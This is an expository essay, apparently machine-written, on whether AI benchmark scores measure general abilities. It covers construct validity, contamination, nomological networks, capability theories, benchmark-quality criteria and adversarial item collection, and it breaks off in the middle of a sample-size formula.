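# Defenses of reading AI benchmark scores as measures of general abilities

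## What does it mean to read a benchmark score as a measure of an ability?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, traces the word to land surveying, where a horizontal groove in a surface gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights.

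Modern benchmarking dates from the late 1980s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had spent years funding machine translation and machine vision research that promised a lot, and it needed a way to measure progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how DARPA gave researchers shared data on concrete problems and then tested their systems on unseen data. MNIST, a well-known benchmark of this type, tests whether a system can identify handwritten digits in small images. Current methods get about 99.87% of them right, so MNIST scores no longer distinguish between good systems.

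It matters what a benchmark score measures, because benchmarks are now used for more than funding decisions. Companies cite them when announcing new models, and Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to them as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that classifying models this way may be meaningless if the benchmarks do not capture the risk itself.

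A hypothetical benchmark has 200 mathematics problems, each stated in a few sentences and each with one correct final answer. A model that solves 170 of them scores 85%.

### Two readings of one score

On the task-level reading, a score of 85% shows only how the model did on these 200 items, or would do on further items drawn the same way. On the construct-level reading, the same score is evidence of an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, that would also show on other items and other tasks. The arithmetic is the same on both readings and doesn't support one over the other.

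A construct is an attribute that people infer from behaviour and cannot observe directly. Salaudeen and colleagues contrast it with a criterion, which can be measured directly. Accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook is a criterion, because one can set the questions and count the right answers. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, because no finite count of right answers is the same thing as mathematical reasoning. An ability is a construct too, specifically a disposition to succeed on a range of tasks. Much of the AI literature uses the word "capability" instead.

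Statisticians represent a construct by a latent variable, a quantity they never observe but estimate from the pattern of answers. Such a model can separate the test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the test. A score of 85% on hard items indicates more ability than 85% on easy items, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* credits psychology with developing the statistical tools to distinguish the two. But even if the statistics produce one number per AI model that accounts for the answers well, someone still has to argue that the number represents mathematical reasoning and not, say, skill at guessing what test-writers want.

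That argument concerns construct validity: the degree to which a test measures the construct that it is supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl gave the idea its classic statement in 1955. In the passage that Branford and Kraft (2026) quote in *The Benchmark Trap*, they say that the question comes up whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality that has no operational definition. A ruler raises no such question. An intelligence test does, and so does a benchmark of mathematical reasoning. (Philosophers and psychometricians disagree about whether validity belongs to the test itself or to the interpretation that people put on its scores.)

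### A ladder of claims

Between the two readings lie several possible claims about the model that solved 170 of 200 problems, each bolder than the one before:

1. It solved 85% of these 200 items.
2. It would solve about 85% of all items written the same way.
3. It would do about as well on the same mathematics in other formats.
4. It is good at mathematical reasoning.
5. It has a high level of general ability.

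Freiesleben and Zezulka write the underlying logic as M ∧ A → I. A measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A, and more theoretical inferences need more assumptions.

Even the claim about these 200 items depends on a few modest assumptions. The answer key must be right, the grading must accept correct answers that are phrased oddly, and a second run must give a similar result, which isn't guaranteed because language models often answer the same question differently on different tries. Anyone with the items and the model can check these assumptions.

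Generalizing from these 200 items to all items written the same way requires statistics. If the 200 items are treated as a random draw from a much larger pool, the standard error of the score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 0.025, and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of 85%, is about 80 to 90%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of that work, covers tests of 22 language models. On a benchmark of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized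 accuracy, so one model's higher score on the benchmark did not establish that it would do better on new questions of the same kind.

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that make this inference sound. The items must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Benchmarks most obviously fail the first condition through contamination, the presence of benchmark items or close copies of them in a model's training data. Suppose the training data held 100 of the 200 problems and the model recalled those answers. It would still be true that the model solved 85% of these items, but it solved only 70 of the 100 problems that were new to it. Its rate on fresh items is therefore probably nearer 70% than 85%, well outside the interval.

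With 20,000 problems and the same 85% score, the interval would narrow to about 84.5 to 85.5%. That precision does not support the remaining claims. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, stresses that a more precise estimate of performance on the benchmark's own kind of item doesn't help if that performance does not carry over to the ability. School examiners have long faced the same gap. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the exam body Cambridge Assessment, separates the tasks that an exam might reasonably have included, which the validity theorist Michael Kane calls the universe of generalisation, from the broader domain in which people want to know what a student can do.

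Applying the score to the same mathematics in another format, such as problems given as tables instead of sentences or questions that ask for a full derivation instead of only a number, requires the extra assumption that performance is robust, meaning that it stays much the same when such features change. This assumption can be tested, and the best-studied case comes from computer vision. ImageNet is a large benchmark of labelled photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues (2019) rebuilt it, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could, and found that models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new photographs, though their ranking hardly changed. Comparisons with other image collections had similar results, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the absolute scores do not transfer reliably but the order of the models mostly does.

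If mathematics benchmarks behave like that, the model with 170 correct answers would probably still beat a model with 120 on reformatted problems, but it probably would not score 85% again. They may not behave like that, because the ImageNet evidence comes from image classifiers and applies to language models only by analogy.

The claim about other formats goes beyond the task-level reading, but it doesn't yet mention an ability, and one could defend it by testing each format in turn. The construct-level reading gives a reason to expect success even on formats that nobody has tried, because it says the model reasons well about mathematics and those formats require mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) presents this as the reason to want scores that reflect a capability, arguing that they would let researchers explain why a model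 succeeds at certain tasks and predict whether it will succeed at new, related ones.

Reading the score as a measure of mathematical reasoning requires more conceptual assumptions. The problems have to call for mathematical reasoning and cover its main parts, and the scoring has to reflect success at it. For the invented benchmark, each of these assumptions is open to doubt. Its two hundred problems, each with a single final answer, don't test proof or the ability to notice that a question makes no sense. Marking only the final answer also gives full credit to a lucky guess. All three assumptions depend on what "mathematical reasoning" means. Branford and Kraft, drawing on *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach and colleagues, 2025), observe that a software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in one application, while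 a cognitive scientist wants to compare it with human thinking. Both would say they want to measure mathematical ability, but a benchmark that served one of them might be useless to the other.

The best evidence here comes from comparing scores across benchmarks, not from the 85% itself. If several mathematics benchmarks measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Their scores should also agree more closely with one another than with scores on, for instance, reading comprehension (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* treats these two as the core of construct validity. Checking either one takes many models and many tests, so a developer who publishes one model's score on one benchmark has not supplied that evidence, however good the score.

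Salaudeen and colleagues use an example to show how quickly the need for evidence grows as a claim broadens. They consider a system that correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They think this is reasonable evidence that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra questions. They think it is weak evidence of human-expert-level mathematical reasoning, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and monitoring one's own thinking, and olympiad problems provide little evidence of these.

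That objection applies with more force to general ability. Reading a score this way assumes that whatever produces success in mathematics also produces success in law, programming, conversation and other areas, or at least that success in these areas goes together across models. The assumption feels natural, perhaps more than it should, partly because abilities do tend to go together in people. On the hard science questions in the NIST tests, the difficulty labels assigned by the question-writers were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. The labels may simply be poor. But if models and people find different things hard, the way skills go together in people is an uncertain guide to how they go together in models. Results on 200 mathematics problems cannot settle whether success in mathematics goes with success in other areas.

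### The challenge from Raji and colleagues

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji and colleagues object to claims of this kind. Their title alludes to a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. After walking through rooms of sorted objects, he reaches a door labeled "Everything Else", which opens onto the street. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark presented as a measure of general ability fails for the same reasons as the museum, because any such dataset is "inherently specific, finite and contextual". They call presenting it as general "dangerous and deceptive" because people come away with a false picture of what models can do and may use the models accordingly.

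Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for concrete, well-defined tasks. They object to the aim of measuring general ability with a benchmark. They do not call for better general benchmarks, because they think a larger or cleaner dataset would have the same problem. In the mathematics example, they can accept the claims about these items and about items written the same way, but they reject reading the score as a measure of general ability.

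"Finite" is the least troublesome of their three adjectives. The interval of 80 to 90% is already a sound inference from 200 problems to an unlimited supply of problems written the same way. "Specific" and "contextual" cause more difficulty. We can sample problems written the same way because we can say what counts as one, but nobody has a list of all the occasions for mathematical reasoning, let alone for general ability, from which to draw a fair sample. The kind of statistics that produced the interval therefore can't support claims about those abilities. A defender has to show that items can be good evidence of an ability without being a representative sample of its uses, and most of the dispute is about whether that is possible for AI models.

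Branford and Kraft repeat this challenge in 2026, citing a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which rested on contested definitions or had none. A defender of the construct-level reading can accept all of this, and can also think that most existing benchmarks are badly built or that the 85% in the example is worthless because of contamination. The defender holds only that a well-built benchmark can support claims about abilities.

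The defenses bear on different claims. Criteria for repairing benchmarks are meant to support the claims about other formats and about mathematical reasoning. Comparisons with human intelligence tests and animal experiments support inferring an unseen ability from behaviour, which the claim about mathematical reasoning depends on. Success on tasks the model wasn't trained for most directly supports the claim about other formats, and arguably supports broader claims too. Correlations among scores on many different benchmarks bear on general ability, while ability profiles rate a model on several separate abilities without claiming a general one. Arguments from the needs of science and forecasting give researchers a reason to want the bolder claims, but no evidence for them.

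## Can AI research do without claims about abilities?

A cautious researcher could try to end the dispute by never making the bolder claims. She reports that the model solved 85% of the 200 mathematics problems, adds the interval for problems written the same way, and leaves out the word "reasoning". If AI research could get by on reports like hers, nobody would need to defend the construct-level reading. The argument that it can't has three premises:

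1. Researchers report a score because they expect it to hold beyond the items.
2. Nobody can call a score inflated, or a benchmark flawed, without some idea of what it should have measured.
3. A list of results cannot explain why models succeed and fail together.

All of these are plausible. The question is whether a critic who accepts only task-level claims can grant them and still do without abilities.

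### Expecting a score to hold beyond the items

Hardly anyone cares about the 200 problems themselves, and the critic can agree, because estimating performance on further items of the same kind is ordinary statistics. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this requires little explicit measurement theory. The cautious researcher's interval is already an estimate of this kind, and it involves no claim about an ability.

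Her difficulty is with the phrase "the same kind". In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that any set of observations fits several incompatible generalizations. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", his word for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two descriptions differ only for emeralds first examined after that date. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds 2026) applies the puzzle to benchmarks. A model's right answers on a legal test fit "general legal reasoning", but they also fit "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied" and "recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions predict different results only on new kinds of request, so more questions written by the same rule may not distinguish between them.

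Even a cautious researcher has to choose a description of what the model succeeded at, because her data don't determine which description to use. This choice doesn't commit her to a claim about abilities, since she can pick the narrowest description available and accept that it predicts less. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain why a narrow description is less useful to users. Developers offer language models for general use, but each user wants to know about one particular task, which probably appears in no benchmark. To help many such users, a score would have to be interpreted more abstractly than as a report on 200 problems. The critic can reply that it's better to tell users nothing about their task than to tell them something unsupported.

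### Calling a score inflated or a benchmark flawed

Contamination is the usual reason for calling a score inflated, and a critic of ability claims can explain this without mentioning abilities. The score is inflated if the model does worse on fresh items of the same kind. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, observe that benchmark performance predicts performance on similar test sets for the same task often enough that a failed prediction can be evidence of contamination.

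Flawed benchmarks are harder for her. The ImageNet challenge counted a model as correct if the right label was among its five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka give two invented answers for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer. A model that guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks. A model that guesses "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" gets none, even if the photograph shows the dog on a street and every guess is reasonable. Anyone who finds this scoring rule defective is relying on an idea of image classification that the benchmark doesn't supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this idea the intensional description of a task, which describes what the task is instead of listing cases.

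The critic therefore needs intensional tasks, but she can accept them without making claims about abilities, because a task such as labelling photographs isn't a hidden attribute of the model. On Freiesleben and Zezulka's reading, even Raji and colleagues hold that a benchmark can faithfully represent a well-specified task.

A critic can complain that a benchmark with "reasoning" in its name mostly tests recall without committing herself to a view of what reasoning is, although the complaint seems to rely on one. She can argue that if "reasoning" means what people usually mean by it, the items don't test it. Similarly, someone can show that a horoscope fails by astrologers' own standards without accepting astrology. But this argument doesn't show how to build a better reasoning benchmark, because that requires saying what the benchmark should cover. People who want to repair such benchmarks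 therefore need a view of what reasoning is, unlike those who would rather stop making them.

### Explaining why models succeed and fail together

Models kept their ranking when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, as the previous section described, and researchers have found similar patterns on other datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Kornblith and colleagues (2019) tested 16 ImageNet models on other image-classification tasks and found the ranking almost perfectly preserved. Salaudeen and Hardt (2026) took six learning algorithms that had raised scores on ImageNet, trained them on a deliberately different collection called ImageNot, and found similar gains.

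A table of results records this pattern without explaining it. A critic can fairly object that "Some models are better at recognizing images" only renames the pattern, just as Molière's doctor only renames opium's effect when he says that it puts people to sleep because of its dormitive power. An ability claim is useful only if it implies something that isn't already in the table, such as how the models will rank on images that nobody has tried, or which change to a model would raise several scores at once. Models might also succeed together because they had similar training data.

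Saxon and colleagues, who want evaluators to abandon general metrics when deciding whether to deploy a model, concede part of this premise. They complain that researchers publish observations about language models too fast for anyone to follow, and want the field to replicate these findings and turn them into theories. They also allow that terms like "rule-following", which they consider unquantifiable in general, can help frame tests. They suggest that a method for catching a customer-service chatbot that breaks company policy could probably be used for other rule-following problems. Choosing those problems requires assuming that they have something in common with the customer-service case.

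The indispensability argument establishes only that researchers need hypotheses about which tasks belong together to explain results or decide which tests to try next. They usually state these hypotheses in terms of abilities. It doesn't follow that any existing score measures an ability, because researchers could need such a measure and not have one.

### Testing for a stated use

Evaluations also have uses outside science. A company that wants to use a model may not need a theory of its abilities, and the strongest alternative to ability claims here is to test the model on the job itself.

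Psychologists had a way to use tests without making claims about abilities long before AI benchmarks. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguished construct validity from other kinds, two of which they called criterion-oriented. In the procedure they describe for these two, an investigator gives people a test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome he wants to predict, and computes the correlation. He doesn't have to say what the test measures.

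Saxon and colleagues illustrate the idea with Air Canada's language-model chatbot, which promised a customer a bereavement discount that the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian court held the airline liable. The underlying model was presumably one of the GPT series, which did very well on general benchmarks at the time. Saxon and colleagues think general benchmarks were unlikely to predict this failure, whether one calls it a failure of rule-following or of common sense.

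One proposal is for a chatbot's developer to write down the rules the chatbot must follow. A second language model then plays difficult customers, such as a child pranking the chatbot or a panicked traveller stranded at an airport, and a program checks the chatbot's replies against the rules. Under this proposal, evaluations should be constrained (experts can say what counts as going wrong), dynamic (the test cases are generated afresh, so a model can't memorize them) and easy for an organization to run with its own model and rules.

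For the airline, this is more useful than any score for reasoning, but each use needs its own test. Saxon and colleagues admit that such tests are hard to build and that there are countless possible uses. They also expect even dynamic tests to become outdated.

A defender of ability claims might hope to save that labour by inferring an ability from the benchmark, then job performance from the ability. Reynolds objects to this kind of chain. His main concept is projectibility, which is whether evidence from observed cases warrants a particular extension to unobserved ones. Someone can have good warrant for one inference, and for the one that seems to come next, without having warrant for the two together.

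Sometimes the two studies test different things. The first may concern a bare model that answers legal questions from supplied texts, and the second a commercial product that searches a database. Both involve "legal tasks" but have little else in common. Reynolds therefore asks evaluators to compare the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period in each study. He gives the real example of legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested two of the tools and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

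The inference can also fail when all five points match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the defects in its drafts, and Z the defects left after a lawyer has reviewed them. Predicting Z from B requires

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B), summed over the possible draft outcomes d.

A study of how well lawyers catch defects usually gives P(Z | D), which leaves out B. In an invented example, a high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts in 100, most of them with a missing precedent, and reviewers catch 5. A low-scoring system produces 30, most of them with a made-up citation, and reviewers catch 29. The reviewers catch 34 of 40, or 85%. Applying this rate to both systems predicts 1.5 missed defective drafts for the high scorer and 4.5 for the low scorer. The actual numbers are 5 and 1, so the prediction ranks the systems in the wrong order even though the benchmark and the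 review study were both accurate.

Often a firm can avoid this chain of inference. Reynolds gives a fictional example in which employment lawyers test a drafting assistant on 200 of their own requests about termination clauses and 200 about reasonable notice. One of the termination memos has a serious defect. The upper confidence bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, below the 3% that the firm tolerates, so the firm has evidence for using the assistant on those requests. Eighteen of the reasonable notice memos are defective, so the firm has evidence against using it there. The firm never has to ask whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local evidence replaces the inference from the benchmark rather than confirming it.

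This seems right for decisions about deployment, because even a well-supported claim that a model reasons well doesn't show that lawyers will notice its mistakes. But if the firm relies only on the trial, it learns nothing about other types of request, and the results don't automatically apply to the next version of the product. The trial also doesn't explain why the assistant did well on one type of request and badly on the other.

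### What an ability claim asserts

How much a defender has to prove depends on what "this model reasons well" means. Psychologists and educational researchers have developed three main accounts of construct validity, and the sentence means something different under each.

The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and his colleagues gave the most literal account in 2004. They held that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. On this account, a claim about a model's reasoning ability means that the model has this ability and that models with more of it score higher as a result. Samuel Messick and, later, Michael Kane focused on the inference rather than the attribute. They treated such a claim as a conclusion drawn from a score, valid to the extent that evidence and stated assumptions justify it. Cronbach and Meehl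 gave the oldest of these accounts in 1955. They defined a construct by its place in a nomological network, the set of expected relations between it, other constructs and things people can observe. On their account, the claim means that the model's scores fit those expected relations.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that AI researchers should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account rather than Borsboom's, which he thinks requires too much. It's unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have traced some behaviour to identifiable internal parts, so a defender of Borsboom could look for reasoning inside the neural network. But Freiesleben finds that these results mostly concern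 narrow things, such as addition or a fact about Paris, and that nobody has shown a robust mapping from internal structure to anything as broad as reasoning.

Borsboom's followers could also accept that benchmarks don't measure abilities at all. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because ability words can be useful for describing and predicting what a model does even if no inner attribute corresponds to them. Borsboom's followers could instead weaken the account and identify the ability with the behaviour. Freiesleben replies that behaviours don't cause one another. That leaves a set of statistical relations, which is close to a nomological network anyway.

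He has a different complaint about Messick and Kane, whose account covers so much, including the ethical consequences of using a test, that it's hard to tell where construct validity is established. It also gives little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network behind them. Freiesleben and Zezulka work within Kane's approach, and for language models they also require a theory that explains the construct and its relations to other constructs. Reynolds, who also relies on Kane, answers that the complaint doesn't affect him because he uses the approach to examine chains of inference, not to define reasoning.

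### A small network for reasoning

Freiesleben illustrates his view with a fragment of a network for reasoning, which he takes mainly from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
sequence continuation --+
syllogisms -------------+-- REASONING --(+)-- working memory
multistep planning -----+       |
                             (none)
                                |
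                       emotional intelligence
```

The tasks on the left make up reasoning. The plus sign marks an expected positive relation, and "none" marks an expected absence of any relation. A benchmark designer would write tests for each task, check that two independently built tests of the same task agree, and combine the task scores into a reasoning score. Then the designer would test many models, and the network yields two predictions:

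- Models with higher reasoning scores also have higher working-memory scores.
- Reasoning scores are uncorrelated with emotional-intelligence scores.

If the first correlation were near zero, or the second were strongly positive, that would be evidence against the claim that the benchmark measures reasoning as this network defines it. The test needs many models. With 30, a correlation must exceed about 0.36 to rule out a true value of zero at the usual 95% level, so a correlation of 0.2 would not settle either prediction. Even that threshold is too low, because it assumes the models are independent, and Reynolds warns that models with a common lineage are not.

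A failed prediction could mean that the tests are bad or that the network is wrong about language models. Freiesleben expects the benchmarks to be at fault in many cases, because benchmark design is still immature. He notes that some studies suggest language models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. If researchers could always blame the tests, no result would count against the network. But the tests become hard to blame if checks show that independently built tests of reasoning agree with one another, and so do those of working memory, yet the expected correlation is still missing.

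Researchers would then have to revise the network, and Freiesleben accepts that this means revising what "reasoning" means. This is awkward for him, since one reason he recommends starting from a human network is that people will understand the word in its human sense. The further researchers adapt the network to language models, the less a reader who understands the word in the ordinary way can learn from their finding that a model "reasons well."

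Borsboom has another objection to networks. Freiesleben quotes him as saying that "few, if any, theoretical terms in psychology can be unambiguously identified in this way". In the fragment above, for example, if working memory were also unrelated to emotional intelligence, one could swap the labels "reasoning" and "working memory" without changing any relation between the constructs. The two would differ only in the tasks on the left, and people disagree about which tasks belong there.

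Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are sparse because it's hard to test the same people on many constructs, while it's easy to run another benchmark on the same language model. The extra scores help only if a theory predicts how they should be related. Psychology's record is discouraging. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

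Freiesleben's choice of a nomological network is also in tension with the indispensability argument. The best reason for ability claims in science was that they might explain why models succeed and fail together. Borsboom's account would supply an explanation, because it makes the ability a cause. A nomological network mostly describes which scores rise together, and Borsboom insists that correlations, however large, are not enough. Freiesleben answers that a real common cause would produce systematic correlations, so finding them is at least a necessary step, and that even without a cause they give some justification for using the psychological vocabulary. This is a reasonable defense of the vocabulary, but it does little to answer a critic who wants to know why models succeed and fail together.

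### Saying what the score is supposed to mean

Even a complete network doesn't determine how to turn right and wrong answers into a score for reasoning. Freiesleben uses a weighted average of task scores. Jo and Wilson argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026) that averaging already commits an evaluator to a theory. They write an observed result as φ = θ + ε, a true score plus random error. Using the average to measure capability treats every item as equally informative and assumes that the errors cancel out.

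They doubt the second assumption for AI models. A small change in wording can shift a model's answers systematically, and a benchmark usually gives each question a single wording, often written by the same few people. Adding the effect of the wording x to the equation gives φ = θ + s(x) + ε. With one wording per question, nobody can separate s(x) from θ. The cautious researcher's interval therefore holds for problems phrased by the same people, and she can't tell how much of the 85% comes from the phrasing.

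Other theories of capability use the same answers differently. Item response theory, a family of the latent-variable models mentioned earlier, gives more credit for success on hard items. Skill models specify which skills each question needs. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 involves addition and subtraction. Suppose an AI model has mastered only addition. Suppose also that models without the needed skills guess right 20% of the time, and models with them answer wrong 10% of the time. If the question requires both skills, the expected success rate is 20%. If either skill is enough, it's 90%. An evaluator's conclusion from a wrong answer therefore depends on which rule she assumes.

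Jo and Wilson tried four theories on seven open-source language models and eight tasks. Averaging and item response theory generally ranked the models the same way. But one model with the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task received a lower ability estimate for sarcasm, because the sarcasm items were easier. In another comparison, estimates of the models' social reasoning, based on the same answers, rose markedly when the theory included a separate skill for world knowledge, because some errors could then be attributed to missing knowledge. Jo and Wilson drew up the skill maps themselves as a demonstration, and the models were small, so the results show that the choice of theory can matter but not which theory is right.

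They ask evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" that states what a higher score should mean, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation the evaluator has averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions survive under another plausible theory. They consider the objection that benchmarks are only rough tools for quick engineering decisions, and reply that rough tools are legitimate but that using one still means deciding which differences between results matter and which are noise.

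A critic of ability claims can accept the card and write that a higher score means a higher average on items like these, which is one of the meanings Jo and Wilson allow. A developer who writes "mathematical reasoning" has more to fill in, starting with the skills each of the 200 problems requires.

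## What must a benchmark get right to support claims beyond its own items?

A developer who fills in Jo and Wilson's card has stated a claim, but the benchmark may still be too poorly made to support it. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) proposes criteria that a benchmark should meet. It concerns tests of whether a system can read ordinary text and use it, for example to answer questions about a paragraph. Scores had approached or passed human performance on all nine tasks in GLUE, a collection of such tests. When the organisers asked researchers to submit tasks for a successor, SuperGLUE, they had to exclude most of them because the language model BERT already did at least as well as a majority vote of crowdworkers. Yet experts could easily find simple examples that the top-scoring systems got wrong.

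Raji and colleagues doubt that a better dataset could ever measure general ability. Bowman and Dahl have a narrower target. They define a task as a language skill shown in a particular input-output format, such as multiple-choice reading comprehension. A benchmark tests the task on one kind of text, with a concrete dataset and a scoring rule. They think that most benchmarks reflect their tasks badly, and that researchers could build ones that do better. They propose four criteria:

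1. Validity: if one system clearly beats another on the benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task.
2. Reliable annotation: the answer key should be right, and the questions should have clear answers.
3. Statistical power: the benchmark should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference between systems that matters.
4. Disincentives for biased models: the benchmark should favour a model without harmful social biases over an otherwise equal model that has them.

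Bowman and Dahl believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria. The criterion about bias differs from the others because it concerns what a benchmark encourages rather than what it measures. Bowman and Dahl accept that a system can understand language well and still show harmful prejudice, but they worry that researchers share trained models so freely that a model built for science soon ends up in a product. They suggest reporting separate bias tests alongside the main score. SuperGLUE already required a gender-bias test, but most papers reporting SuperGLUE scores left out its result.

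### Validity and the carry-over test

Bowman and Dahl admit that validity is hard to formalize, but they give three minimum conditions for it. The items should reflect the full range of words and constructions used in the relevant kind of text. They should plausibly test every language behaviour that the task calls for. And they should be free enough of artifacts that a system can't score close to humans without showing those behaviours. An artifact is an accidental pattern that gives the answer away. In some datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another, for example, a model can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone.

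If a benchmark meets these conditions, a clear improvement on it should carry over to any other valid and reasonable data for the same task and the same kind of text. The claim is limited to reasonable data because anyone could build a test entirely out of one model's mistakes, and that model would score zero.

In the example of the 200 mathematics problems, one model solved 170 and another 120. A second team could write its own problems of the same type and test both models. If the first model's lead disappears, at least one of the two benchmarks is faulty, though we can't tell which from this result alone. If the lead survives, it is good evidence for both benchmarks, unless they share a flaw, as they might if both teams hired the same crowdworkers. The rebuilt ImageNet did fairly well on a test like this. Scores fell, but the better models stayed ahead.

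Bowman and Dahl admit that nobody has a general method for proving that a benchmark captures the task it is meant to test. They conclude that researchers should make the link between benchmark and task as strong as they can, since they can only test models on concrete benchmarks. A critic who rejects benchmarks for lacking such proof would also have to reject most measurement in psychology. Scope is a more serious limitation, because even a benchmark that met every criterion would support a claim about only one skill in one format on one kind of text. That claim goes beyond the benchmark's own items but falls well short of a claim about general reasoning.

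There is no easy source of valid items. Real search queries reflect what users think the search engine can answer, and items drawn from naturally occurring text often test factual knowledge more than understanding. Experts tend to write items about what their field already studies, and researchers then control the tests used on their own systems. Crowdworkers are cheaper and less partial, but they write many repetitive, easy items.

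### The dispute over adversarial items

Another way to get hard items is to collect only those that a current model fails. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform for doing this. An annotator sees a passage and a target answer, writes an example meant to fool the model, and immediately sees the model's response. Other people then check that the example is correct. Researchers train a stronger model on these examples and use it in the next round. Meta AI, whose researchers helped build the platform, claimed that this process "cannot saturate".

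Bowman and Dahl think that being hard for current models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a benchmark to be good. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, and 50 of those questions are the same. If the benchmark keeps only the 100 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally accurate and differ only in which mistakes they make. Researchers could exploit this by, for example, training a new model on text that the old one never saw, so that the two make different mistakes. Filtering also removes whatever the old model had mastered, even if it is essential to the task, so a new model that had lost those skills wouldn't score any lower.

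Kiela and colleagues anticipate several of these objections and concede some of them. They agree that unnatural items are "a real risk", and report that crowdworkers wrote more diverse sentences when they edited a real product review than when they started from nothing. To avoid depending on one model's mistakes, they recommend using several models with different designs, though they note that results on one early adversarial dataset did not vary dramatically from model to model. They would also test each new system on every earlier round and on any good fixed test set. They write "Obviously, we can't" about accounting for future models that weren't used in collection, and can only assume that current models are collectively good enough for their failures to be informative.

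Adding a fixed test set would solve the problem in the example, because A and B would then score the same on ordinary questions. But this means accepting much of Bowman and Dahl's argument, since the measurement would come from the ordinary questions. Using several models helps less, because a model unlike all of them would still have an advantage.

Dynabench's builders moved towards mixing naturally occurring examples with ones written on the platform. For *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2021) combined 121,634 sentences from both sources and had five crowdworkers check each one. They designed the test portion so that their best models would do no better than chance at labelling a sentence positive, negative or neutral. A low score on that portion is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would misread ordinary reviews. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's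 NLU?* (2023) likewise cautions that adding many adversarial items can give rare events too much weight.

Adversarial collection is still good at exposing inflated scores. Kiela and colleagues report that models with over 90% accuracy on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another could not exceed 50% on later adversarial rounds. Choosing items that models got wrong guarantees part of that drop. But people checked the items, so the failures are real, though nobody knows how common they are in ordinary use.

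The two sides come closest to agreeing on the value of measuring how easily people can make a model err. Kiela and colleagues also want to know how often this happens. In each of their first four tasks, between 33% and 44% of all examples were confirmed model errors. These figures aren't comparable across tasks because the models and interfaces differed. Bowman and Dahl likewise see a place for competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid failures for each of several systems. Such competitions treat all the systems alike, so they avoid the unfairness to A.

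### How many items does a comparison need?

The carry-over test requires a clear improvement, and a small benchmark may not be able to show one. When two models answer the same items, the items that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which model is better. Let d be the share of items that exactly one of the models gets right, and let g be the gap between their accuracies. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

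n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

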